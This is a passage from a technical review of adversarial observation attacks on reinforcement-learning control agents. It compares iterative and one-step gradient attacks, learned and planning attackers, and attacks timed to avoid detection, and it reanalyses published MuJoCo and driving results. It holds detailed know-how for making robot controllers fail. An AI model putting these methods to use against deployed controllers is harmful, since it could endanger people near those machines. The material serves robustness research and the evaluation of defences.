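$$J(s+\eta) \approx \eta^\top A^\top A\,\eta, \qquad \nabla J \approx 2A^\top A\,\eta .$$

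The KL divergence for a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance has the same form, with $\tfrac12 A^\top \Sigma^{-1} A$ in the middle.

The gradient is proportional to the current perturbation, so an attack that starts with no perturbation has nothing to amplify. The formula also gives the same value for $\eta$ and $-\eta$, so the maxima come in pairs that push the actions in opposite directions. In the tanh example, the two maxima differ only because of the policy's curvature, which the quadratic approximation ignores.

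With several actions, even a linear policy can have a bad local maximum. Suppose that the clean observation is $(0,0)$ and the policy computes two actions, $x_1 + x_2$ and $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$. The loss is

$$J = (\eta_1 + \eta_2)^2 + 0.25\,(\eta_1 - \eta_2)^2 .$$

If both coordinates move by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, $J$ is $4\varepsilon^2$. If they move by $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions, $J$ is only $\varepsilon^2$, but the gradient at that corner points out of the box in both coordinates, so the attack stays there. BIM with small steps ends at one of these lower-valued corners from 20% of the starting points in the box.

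### Random starts and noisy gradients

The most common remedy is PGD's random start, which has practically no chance of landing exactly on the clean input.

Duan and colleagues use a much smaller shift in DAPGD, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, or 1% of their budget, to each coordinate. Their description of the method does not explain the noise, but DAPGD needs it because the Bhattacharyya distance between two identical distributions is also at its minimum. In the two-action example, a start this close to the clean input would lead to a poor corner about 16% of the time, so it does about as well as a uniform start. A uniform start has an advantage when the policy is strongly curved, since it can begin in parts of the box that no route from the centre reaches.

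Zhang and colleagues keep the clean start and add noise to the gradient instead. Their method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which combines each gradient step with a random Gaussian one:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(x_k + \eta_k \nabla J(x_k) + \sqrt{2\eta_k/\beta_k}\;\xi\Big).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, and a larger $\beta_k$ makes the noise weaker. The printed formula has a minus sign before the gradient, although the aim is to maximise $J$. Taken literally, it would pull the observation back towards the clean one.

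They found that the noise was enough to move the attack away from the clean input. It can also free the attack from a shallow local maximum later, which a random start alone cannot do. They caution that the attack gives only a lower bound on the largest possible change in the action, and that this bound may be far below the true maximum. Their alternative, convex relaxation, computes an upper bound for the whole box and so needs no starting point.

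In the MAD attack, Zhang and colleagues add the noise before they take the sign. The gradient is zero at the clean input, so the first step moves each coordinate by a full step, up or down at random. In the two-action example, the coordinates move in opposite directions half the time, which sends the attack toward a poor corner far more often than a uniform start does. The slopes along that route are a quarter as steep as along the better one, so later noise can more easily reverse the attack's direction. How often this happens depends on $\beta$.

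### Restarts

A random start gets the attack moving, but not necessarily towards the best maximum. In the tanh example, a single uniform start finds the better maximum half the time. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) describes the same difficulty for classifiers, where the initial gradient may lead towards one wrong class although the attack could reach a different one. Attacks are usually run from several random starts, keeping the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for instance, evaluates image classifiers with 20-step PGD from three starts and keeps the classifier's worst result for each image.

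With three uniform starts, the chance of missing the better maximum falls to 12.5% in the tanh example and to under 1% in the two-action example. The computation triples, which matters if the attack must keep up with a running controller. By the earlier estimate, roughly 25 iterations fit in one time step of Walker2d, which is enough for two runs of 12 iterations but not three runs of ten.

More restarts do not always produce more varied results. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites earlier work warning that random starts can give nearly identical network outputs, in which case the attack keeps finding similar results. Output-diversified initialisation addresses this by choosing a random direction in output space and using the first few iterations to push the output that way.

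This idea suits continuous actions. The attacker first increases $u^\top\pi(x)$, where $u$ is a direction in action space, and then switches to the distance loss. The gradient of $u^\top\pi(x)$ at the clean input is $A^\top u$, which is generally not zero. With one action there are only two directions, up and down, so two runs cover both sides and no randomness is needed. With six torques, raising and lowering each in turn takes 12 runs. In the two-action example, four such runs reach all four corners. These runs may miss the best maximum if the policy is curved, but they are less likely than random starts to repeat one another.

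The attacker also needs a rule for choosing among the results. The obvious rule, picking the largest action change, can't distinguish between two changes of equal size, even if one does far more harm. If a reliable critic is available, it is better to run the attack with the distance loss and use the critic to choose among the results.

### Sampled actions and shifted targets

Some attacks avoid the zero gradient by changing the loss slightly. Duan and colleagues' version of PGD compares sampled actions, and two samples from the same Gaussian are almost never equal, so the gradient is nonzero even at the clean input. This probably explains how FGSM, one of their baselines, lowered the reward in all three of their tasks even though its standard form takes its only step from the clean input.

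Sampling keeps disturbing the attack after it has begun to move, which a random start does not. Suppose that the tanh policy's output is the mean of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the attacker draws both actions again at every iteration. The first step is equally likely to go up or down. Even at the upper edge, where the mean has shifted by 0.127, about a third of the attack's steps point back towards the clean input.

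Schott and colleagues say that the random target in their one-step attack gives perturbations "with high stochasticity" while concentrating on directions that affect the policy's decision. The target must also differ from the clean action for the attack to work, because their step divides the gradient by its own length. With the clean action as the target, the gradient would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. They do not mention the zero gradient as a reason for the random target.

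### Starting with a critic

With a critic loss, the attacker can start from the true observation, as BIM does, because the gradient there is generally nonzero unless the clean action is a local optimum of the critic's estimate. Zhang and colleagues therefore start their critic-based attack at that point. The gradient also determines the direction of the first step, which is towards actions with lower estimated return.

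Starting from the clean input without noise is useful with their hybrid loss, which combines a critic with the KL divergence. The divergence has zero gradient there, so the critic alone determines the first step, however little weight it has. The divergence then tends to push the action further from the clean one, on whichever side the first step moved it. The weight still matters in later iterations, when the gradients of the two terms may point in different directions.

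### How to recognise a stalled attack

An attack labelled BIM on a continuous policy must therefore use a loss with a nonzero slope at the clean input, or depart from strict BIM. The departure may be accidental. If the code computes the clean action in a large batch and the perturbed action separately, rounding can make the two differ in the last digits. The sign function turns even a slope of 0.00000001 into a full step, so rounding error determines the direction of the attack. The attack might work on one computer and stall on another.

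A stalled attack leaves the agent's reward unchanged, which looks like perfect robustness. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent averaged a reward of 3,168 on Hopper without an attack, 2,915 under random noise and 1,505 under MAD. If they had left the noise out of MAD's gradient and started at the clean observation, the reward should have stayed around 3,168, and a gradient attack would have seemed weaker than random noise.

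The fault is easy to detect. At each time step, an attacker can record the distance between the attack's final observation and the clean one. If the distance is always zero, the attack had no effect. In a simulator, the attacker can also run the same episode with and without the attack, using the same random seed. If the two rewards are exactly equal, the agent probably received identical observations in both runs.

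The same fault is more harmful in training. If a developer penalises the largest action change that the attack can find, and the attack stalls, the penalty is always zero and has no effect. Training then produces an ordinary agent that the developer believes is robust.

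## From one perturbed observation to a whole episode

BIM looks for the most harmful observation at a single time step, but the attacker wants a low return over an episode of perhaps 1,000 steps. The usual solution is to run BIM again at every time step:

```
s = initial state
repeat until the episode ends:
    x = result of N BIM iterations for the true observation s
    a = policy(x)
    s = next true state, after action a in state s
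```

The budget applies separately at each time step, so the false observation is always within $\varepsilon$ of the current true one. But the true state can drift much further than $\varepsilon$ from where it would have been without the attack. With ten iterations per time step, a full Hopper episode takes 10,000 gradient computations.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses the same loop. At each control step, its attack makes a fixed number of gradient updates, delivers the result, and starts a new search from the next observation. It never tests candidate actions in the real environment, so the attacker gets only one attempt at each step.

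### How small errors build up

Suppose that a robot's lean, in degrees, follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + a_t,$$

where the action $a_t$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Without control, the lean grows by a fifth at every step. Beyond 2.5 degrees it grows by more than 0.5 per step, so no action can bring the robot back.

The robot starts upright, and the attacker always reports a lean 1 degree lower than the true one. A firm policy responds to the reported lean $\hat x$ with $a = -0.7\hat x$, and a soft policy with $a = -0.3\hat x$.

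| Time step | Lean, firm policy | Lean, soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.95 |
| 18 | 1.40 | 2.55 |

The firm policy makes the larger error at the first step, so it would score as more vulnerable under a loss based on action distance. But it normally removes half of any lean at each step, so the lean levels off at 1.4 degrees however long the attack lasts. The soft policy normally removes only a tenth, and the lean passes 2.5 degrees at step 18, after which the robot falls even if the attack stops.

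This attack works because its errors all point the same way. Repeated BIM does not guarantee this. For the soft policy, reporting 1 degree too much changes the action by the same amount as reporting 1 degree too little, so if the attack uses a distance loss and a random start, the direction of the error is random at every time step. The errors then partly cancel, and the lean has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 degrees. The attacker can avoid this by starting each search from the previous time step's perturbation.

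### The attacker's decision problem

Zhang and colleagues describe the whole attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The state-adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of false observations the attacker may present in state $s$. For BIM, this set is the box around $s$.

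The attacker is a function $\nu$ that assigns one member of $B(s)$ to each true state $s$, and the victim acts according to $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. Under this definition, the attacker always presents the same false observation in the same state. This is true of strict BIM but not of PGD with a random start. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible attacker needs no randomness.

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process of his own. His action is the choice of false observation, and his reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The victim's value under the best attack, $\tilde V$, satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

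$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The term $\tilde V(s')$ includes the effect of future attacks, assuming the attacker makes them as well as possible. An ordinary critic's estimate does not include this effect, and MAD does not account for the future at all.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to solve the equation. The attacker can start with any guess for $\tilde V$, insert it on the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so with a discount factor of 0.99, about 230 passes are enough to cut the error by a factor of ten. This is easy with three states, but Hopper would have 100 billion states even if each of its 11 coordinates could take only ten values.

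Their three-state example shows that an attack can change which policy is best. In one state the second of two actions earns a point, and in the other two states the first action does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always chooses correctly is worth 100. An attacker who can report any state as any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to zero. A policy that picks actions by tossing a coin is worth 50 with or without the attack, because its choices don't depend on its observations. Under attack, no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from all three starting states.

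The example depends on an attacker who can hide the state completely. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* considers the opposite case, in which no permitted false observation changes the optimal action. This assumption almost directly implies that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack.

### What the bound on lost value says

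The theorem that motivates MAD also comes from this framework. It bounds the lost value, $V_\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)$, by a constant times $\delta$, the largest total variation distance the attacker can create between the clean and perturbed action distributions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.01.

The constant, $2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\,R_{\max}$, is so large because errors build up. If a clean agent and an attacked one start in the same state, we can match their random choices so that they take the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. They stay in the same state as long as their actions match. The probability that their actions have differed within $t$ steps is at most $t\delta$, and from then on their rewards can differ by up to $2R_{\max}$ per step. Summing the discounted expected differences gives at most $2\delta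 R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is nearly the theorem's bound.

Using the exact probability of parting, $1-(1-\delta)^t$, gives a better bound:

$$\frac{2\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound never exceeds 200 $R_{\max}$, the largest loss any attack can cause. It is about 100 $R_{\max}$ for $\delta = 0.01$ and 183 $R_{\max}$ for $\delta = 0.1$. A better proof therefore doesn't help much. If the agents can diverge after ten steps on average, the bound has to allow for almost the maximum loss, because it includes no assumption about whether the robot can recover.

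For Gaussian policies, a small shift in the mean is enough to produce a total variation distance of 0.01. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by a small amount $d$, their total variation distance is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. The mean can therefore move by only 2.5% of a standard deviation before the original theorem stops being informative. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives twice the total variation distance, because that part of their paper measures it on a scale from 0 to 2. The error is harmless in their training method, because they tune the weight of the penalty anyway.

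Deterministic policies need a further adjustment because any change in the action, however small, makes the distance 1. The researchers add hypothetical Gaussian noise to the action before applying the theorem.

### Why the most harmful action now can be the wrong choice

Suppose an undisturbed walker would earn 100 points over the rest of an episode, and the attacker can falsify the next two observations. Each time, the attacker can make the walker stumble and lose 3 points. At the first time step, the attacker could instead cause an unusually long stride, which gains the walker 1 point for speed but leaves its legs far apart. The undisturbed policy would recover easily from this posture, but a second false observation makes the walker fall and lose 50 points.

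| First action | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stride | 100 | 97 |
| Stumble | 97 | 94 |
| Long stride | 101 | 51 |

A perfectly accurate critic for the undisturbed victim gives the middle column. An attacker who uses this critic chooses the stumble, and the victim ends with 94 points instead of 51. More BIM iterations or restarts would only produce the stumble more reliably. The attacker needs the last column and could estimate it by training a new critic on attacked episodes, provided that those episodes included some long strides.

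*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks that ignore the future "myopic". It gives the example of an attacker who only stops the agent from taking its best action, even though he could have led it into a trap.

An attacker sometimes does best by leaving the observation alone. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) constructs a grid in which the paths to the reward and to the penalty both leave the same cell to the right. An attack that always steers the victim away from its preferred action keeps it from going right, and so from reaching the penalty.

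Planned attacks can also defeat a victim that doesn't use a neural network. In a grid example from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the victim looks up the optimal action for its position in an exact table. By shifting the reported position by just one cell, the attacker can lead the victim into a trap again and again.

### Planning with a learned model

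To plan ahead, the attacker needs to predict how the robot will respond to an action. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* proposes an attack that first learns a model of the dynamics and then uses it to choose perturbations. The paper reports that, on four MuJoCo bodies (Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid), this attack was much more effective and efficient than attacks without a model at lowering performance and driving the agents into unsafe states.

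An attack of this kind can use BIM for the second step. Let $f(s,a)$ be the learned prediction of the next state, and let $s_{\text{bad}}$ be an unsafe state, such as a robot lying on the ground. Starting from the current state $s_0$, the attacker looks $H$ steps ahead and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \|s_i - s_{\text{bad}}\|^2, \qquad s_{i+1} = f\big(s_i,\, \pi(s_i + \eta_i)\big),$$

over the perturbations $\eta_0, \dots, \eta_{H-1}$. Each iteration computes the gradient for all of them, takes a sign step and clips each perturbation to its own box. The attacker then delivers only the first perturbation and plans again from the next true observation. This limits the damage from prediction errors, which tend to grow over the planning horizon.

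The leaning robot needs a horizon of only one step. If the unsafe state is a large lean to one side, every search pushes in that direction and the errors no longer cancel. In the long-stride example, a target that describes the fallen robot would probably require a horizon of at least two steps, since the robot falls only after the second action.

The demonstration-guided attack looks one step ahead and does not need the victim's gradients. The attacker trains a substitute policy and a dynamics model on recorded demonstrations, then computes gradients through both and a safety constraint. As in the corrected critic attack, the attacker perturbs only the policy's input, and the dynamics model receives the clean observation.

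*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier planning attack, the "enchanting attack", on agents playing Atari games. It uses a network trained to predict future video frames. The attack samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to a chosen target, and samples again around those. It then alters the current frame to make the agent take the first planned action, and replans at the next step. The attack led agents to the target state more than 70% of the time.

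The plan assumes that the attacker can make the agent take any action. This is plausible for a game with a few buttons and an attack that usually works, but much less so for six torques, because the attacks that Ali and colleagues considered could rarely produce a chosen action on the MuJoCo walker. The formula above avoids this problem by including the victim's policy in the prediction, so the planner considers only actions that the budget allows.

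### Training a network to attack

The attacker can also learn to plan by trial and error. In their paper on learned adversaries, the researchers who introduced MAD train a second network with PPO to solve the attacker's decision process. The network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the code clips to the box. The victim then acts, and the attacking network receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The victim is part of the environment during training, so the attacker needs to run it but doesn't need its gradients.

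All the planning takes place during training. At each time step of the actual attack, one pass through a small network replaces the $N$ iterations of BIM. However, each pair of victim and budget requires a separate training run.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports the average rewards of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes, shown in the next table. The critic attack minimises $V$.

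| Task | No attack | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The learned attacker had the strongest result on every task. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it made the robots run backwards, while Robust Sarsa made them stop moving, which left a small positive reward. Running backwards requires a coordinated gait over many time steps, which an attacker is unlikely to find by choosing the most harmful action at each step. On Walker2d, the advantage over Robust Sarsa is less certain, because the gap of 250 points is only about twice its standard error.

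The researchers trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings for each victim and reported the lowest reward. For Robust Sarsa, they did the same with 30 critics. The table therefore compares the results of two extensive searches, and a single training run would usually give a weaker attack.

They put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their trained attacker, and their full results support that caution. A truly optimal attacker would do at least as well as any other method with the same budget, but Robust Sarsa drove the reward lower than the learned attacker did on five of the 28 victims, which included some trained to resist attacks.

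### Learning a direction and solving for the perturbation

The attacking network has to choose a value for every coordinate of the observation, which means 111 values on Ant and thousands for an image. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes learning needlessly hard, because a perturbation matters only through its effect on the victim's action, which on Ant consists of eight torques.

PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) divides the work between two components. A network called the director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's action. An optimisation routine called the actor then finds the false observation that pushes the action furthest in that direction. The director handles the planning, since it learns from the victim's later rewards. The actor needs the victim's gradients but no information about future steps.

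In the simplest form of the problem, for a deterministic policy and a direction $u$, the actor maximises $u^\top \pi(x)$ within the box. BIM can start this search from the clean observation, as in output-diversified initialisation. Unlike random starts, the director also keeps the attack consistent between time steps.

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal attack exists that pushes the policy as far as possible in some direction, so the director only has to find the direction. Their proof covers finite decision processes, where the attacker shifts probability from one action to another. It does not directly apply to a single continuous torque, because a moderate change might topple a robot while a larger one might carry it past the dangerous posture.

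*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tested PA-AD and the earlier learned attacker on the same ordinarily trained agents:

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
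| Ant | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Each of the two methods was strongest on two tasks. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks, at least for these agents. On Hopper, PA-AD did slightly worse than Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan for a continued attack. PA-AD's clearest advantage was on Ant, which has by far the largest observation of the four tasks, as expected from the argument about dimension. But dimension can't fully explain the rankings, which differ between Walker2d and HalfCheetah even though both have 17 observation coordinates and six torques.

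### Imitating the worst policy

Qiaoben and colleagues also combine reinforcement learning with a gradient attack. They first train a "deceptive policy" to control the robot directly and earn as little reward as possible. Then, at each time step, they run ten iterations of PGD to make the victim's action distribution as similar as possible to the deceptive policy's.

Attacks that use an ordinary critic rest on the assumption that the victim will behave normally after the current step, whereas the two-stage attack rests on the assumption that the victim will follow the worst possible policy. The victim's actual behavior will fall between these two, since a small budget lets the attacker control the robot only partly. Partly imitating the deceptive policy might even be harmless if that policy works only with precise torques.

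The two-stage attack reduced the reward of PPO agents to 112 on Hopper, −30 on Walker2d, −315 on HalfCheetah and −841 on Ant. Under MAD, the agents still earned between 902 and 1,869 on the same tasks. The learned attacker did better than the two-stage attack only on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the reward to −658. The researchers trained five deceptive policies and reported the median result, which is more cautious than reporting the best.

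Two details make the comparison less reliable. The Walker2d budget was 0.15, three times the value in the study of learned attackers. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa left a reward of 2,808, compared with only 794 in that study at nearly the same budget. Qiaoben and colleagues say they used that study's released agents, so their version of Robust Sarsa was probably poorly tuned.

### Attacking only some of the time steps

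An attacker may want to interfere as rarely as possible to avoid detection. Lin and colleagues limit the number of attacked time steps in addition to the size of each perturbation. Choosing the best set of time steps is intractable, because an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible sets, so they use a simple rule. The attacker computes

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

and attacks only when this exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action when the choice matters. In Pong, the agent has little preference while the ball is far away, and a perturbation then has no effect on the score. A perturbation just before the ball arrives can make it miss.

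On five Atari games, the timed attack reduced the reward as much as attacking every frame, while altering only about a quarter as many frames. It also takes less computation on average, since computing $c(s)$ needs only one pass through the policy. But an intruder has no more time for each attack, because every perturbation must still be ready before the agent acts.

The rule does not work for the usual Gaussian policy. If $\pi(a|s)$ is a probability density, its maximum depends only on the covariance and its minimum is effectively zero. When the covariance is the same in every state, so is $c(s)$, and the attacker would perturb either every observation or none. The attacker could instead run BIM at every step and apply the perturbation only if a critic predicts a large enough loss. That would make the attack harder to detect but wouldn't save any computation.

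Timing may also matter in a different way for a moving body. When the leaning robot uses the soft policy, an attack on every fourth time step never tilts it past about 0.9 degrees, because it partly recovers during the three steps in between. The attacker would falsify 250 observations over 1,000 steps with almost no effect, whereas falsifying the first 18 in a row is enough to make the robot fall.

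## Measured effect on continuous control agents

Published tests on continuous agents do not show that many small steps reliably do more damage than one large step. The choice of loss usually matters more than the number of iterations. Few of these tests use the name BIM, so most of the evidence concerns PGD and other closely related methods.

### One step against many

Three research groups ran both FGSM and an iterative attack on continuous agents. In 2022 Ali and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on the MuJoCo walker with a budget of 8/255, 20 iterations and 100 runs per attack. Duan and colleagues attacked TRPO agents that drive simulated cars in three tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. Their budget was 0.1, and they measured rewards over 1,000 episodes in three experiments.

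Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested SAC agents on highway driving and on LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. They used ten iterations and five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes per budget. They report the return averaged over this range of budgets as a fraction of the return without an attack.

| Task | Agent | No attack | FGSM | PGD (iterations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
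| Walker | PPO | not reported | 52 | 71 (20) |
| Goal | TRPO | 26.0 | 23.1 | 24.6 (50), 23.0 (100) |
| Circle | TRPO | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.4 (50), 40.9 (100) |
| Button | TRPO | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 (50), 7.0 (100) |
| LunarLander | SAC | 1 | 0.967 | 0.590 (10) |
| Highway | SAC | 1 | 1.002 | 1.004 (10) |

Iterating did clearly more damage than a single step only on LunarLander. In the three car tasks, 50 iterations did less damage than a single step, and 100 iterations did about as much as a single step. On the walker, 20 iterations did slightly less damage than one, and on the highway neither attack had any effect.

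The car results are surprising because 50 steps of 2/255 can reach any point that one step of 0.1 can reach. Something other than total step distance must have limited the iterative attack.

### Noisy gradients

Duan and colleagues' version of PGD compares sampled actions, so some of its steps point in random directions and cancel each other out. The same sampling noise probably affected FGSM, but its single step moves each coordinate by the full budget regardless of the gradient's sign.

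Two other attacks help test this explanation. EOTPGD averages the gradient over several random samples before each step, and MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of gradients from earlier steps. Both should cancel much of the noise. TPGD avoids sampling by using the KL divergence between the two action distributions, and DAPGD uses the Bhattacharyya distance. The table shows the rewards after 50 iterations.

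| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| PGD | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 21.7 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| EOTPGD | 21.0 | 40.3 | 7.1 |
| TPGD | 20.3 | 33.9 | 6.5 |
| DAPGD | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |

MI-FGSM and EOTPGD both did more damage than plain PGD and FGSM in every task. Running EOTPGD for another 50 iterations lowered the reward by less than 0.1 on Goal and Circle and by 0.3 on Button. One would expect this if noise was the reason plain PGD needed so many iterations.

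However, noise does not explain the whole gap between PGD and TPGD. Averaging the gradients closed 84% of the gap on Goal and 71% on Button, but only 15% on Circle. Duan and colleagues do not say how many samples EOTPGD averaged, so some noise may remain.

The losses also weight the two actions differently. If the policy's covariance is fixed, EOTPGD with enough samples increases the unweighted squared distance between mean actions, while TPGD's KL divergence gives more weight to the action with the lower variance. If that action is steering, the difference could greatly affect how well a car drives in a circle.

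DAPGD's advantage over TPGD is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Duan and colleagues report that, on average, DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67% more than the best other attack. Most of that average comes from Button, where the figure is 44.7%, compared with 6.5% on Goal and 4.8% on Circle. The two attacks' best results on Button differ by 1.2 points, with a standard deviation across experiments of 0.3 for DAPGD and 0.8 for TPGD.

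### Are the policies nearly linear?

Iteration might also fail to help when the policy network is small and smooth. Duan and colleagues' networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. If such a policy is nearly linear within the box of allowed perturbations, later gradients are mostly the same as the first useful one.

The results fit this account without confirming it. EOTPGD and TPGD gained little from a second 50 iterations, but that shows only that 50 were enough. A better test would be a single step with TPGD's loss from a random starting point. Duan and colleagues do not report such a test, so we cannot separate the effects of the loss and iteration on Circle.

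On LunarLander, by contrast, PGD did more damage than FGSM. The SAC agent's best training return was 286. If its clean return in the tests was similar, it averaged about 277 under FGSM and 169 under PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks exploit the smooth gradients of such policies, but smoothness alone should help FGSM as well. For PGD to do better, the gradient must change within the perturbation box, or PGD must start from a better point.

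Policy curvature or a random start could make PGD affect SAC differently from FGSM. SAC normally passes its actions through a hyperbolic tangent, which makes the policy curved. The benchmark's PGD also has an optional random start, while FGSM begins at the clean observation, where it would have almost no gradient to follow if the loss measures distance from the clean action. Mohan and colleagues do not define the loss they used for SAC, so this remains a guess.

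PGD did more damage than FGSM, and a larger budget cannot explain the difference. For continuous agents, the researchers limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to $\varepsilon$, but their printed formula for FGSM moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$. With LunarLander's eight coordinates, that would make the FGSM perturbation 2.8 times as long as the limit. PGD's perturbation was therefore no longer than FGSM's, and possibly much shorter. The Euclidean limit also means that this PGD is not quite the sign-and-clip method that BIM uses.

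The SAC agent may be robust on the highway, or the attack budgets may be too small to matter. The agent does use its observations. Its return under PGD fell to 0.530 of the clean level when the researchers replaced each observation with the average of the last three, a filter meant to protect the agent.

A PPO agent on the highway task scored 1.000 under every reported combination of attack and filter. The agent may be ignoring its observations, or many different actions may earn the same return in that task. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how well a policy that relies on its sensors would resist an attack.

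On LunarLander, the same averaging filter raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. However, the attack used the gradients of the policy alone, so an attacker who also included the filter in the gradient calculation might lower the score further.

### Doubts about the walker results

Ali and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO walker and two agents trained with the ATLA and RADIAL methods to resist attacks. Their results suggest that iteration makes little difference, but several of the results are odd.

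| Attack | Iterations | Ordinary agent | ATLA agent | RADIAL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 52 | 351 | −49 |
| PGD | 20 | 71 | 330 | −49 |
| MI-FGSM | 20 | 76 | 331 | −49 |
| iACADIA | 20 | 67 | 325 | −50 |
| miACADIA | 20 | 52 | 322 | −50 |
| aiACADIA | 20 | 52 | 321 | −51 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | −5 | −7 | −18 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,000 | −7 | −14 | −14 |

In Walker2d, a time step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the robot earns 125 points per metre of forward travel, plus one point for each step it stays upright. The 19-point gap between FGSM and PGD on the ordinary agent equals only 15 centimetres of travel, or about 0.15 seconds of standing. The robot probably fell almost at once under both attacks, so this comparison is a poor test of which attack is stronger.

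The Carlini–Wagner attack, with only 20 iterations, produced lower rewards than the sign attacks on the ordinary and ATLA agents. But it had a different kind of budget, and the sign attacks used cross-entropy loss, which was unsuitable, so running them for more iterations may only have further increased the wrong quantity.

The RADIAL agent scored about −50 under every gradient-sign attack, which is worse than the undefended agent. A defence should not normally make an agent more vulnerable. Ali and colleagues give no unattacked score for either agent, so readers can't check whether the agents could walk without an attack. The mean and standard deviation under the 1,000-iteration Carlini–Wagner attack are also the same for both defended agents, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

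The ordinary agent's collapse looks suspicious compared with results for other walkers. In the 2021 tests of learned attackers, the strongest attack still left an ordinary PPO walker with 1,086 points at a budget of 0.05. It is hard to believe that one FGSM step with an unsuitable loss did far more damage at 8/255, or about 0.03. The two budgets may be in different units, or there may be a fault in how the agent received its observations, such as missing normalisation. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports scores without an attack, it is weak evidence about iteration.

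### Changing the loss

Tests that compare losses have found much larger differences. The 2020 paper that introduced MAD and Robust Sarsa tested both on undefended PPO agents. Both attacks take repeated sign steps inside the same box, so they differ mainly in their loss. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes. The critic attack is the version that minimises $V$.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Hybrid |
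|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Walker2d, MAD did no better than random noise, although Robust Sarsa found very harmful observations in the same box. The researchers used ten iterations for the MAD-style search in training, according to their appendix. A longer search with MAD's loss might have changed the actions more, but that loss does not steer the search towards changes that make the walker fall.

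The choice of loss mattered much less on Humanoid, where MAD did nearly as much damage as Robust Sarsa. Perhaps almost any large change in action makes the humanoid fall, so an attacker gains little from knowing which change is worst.

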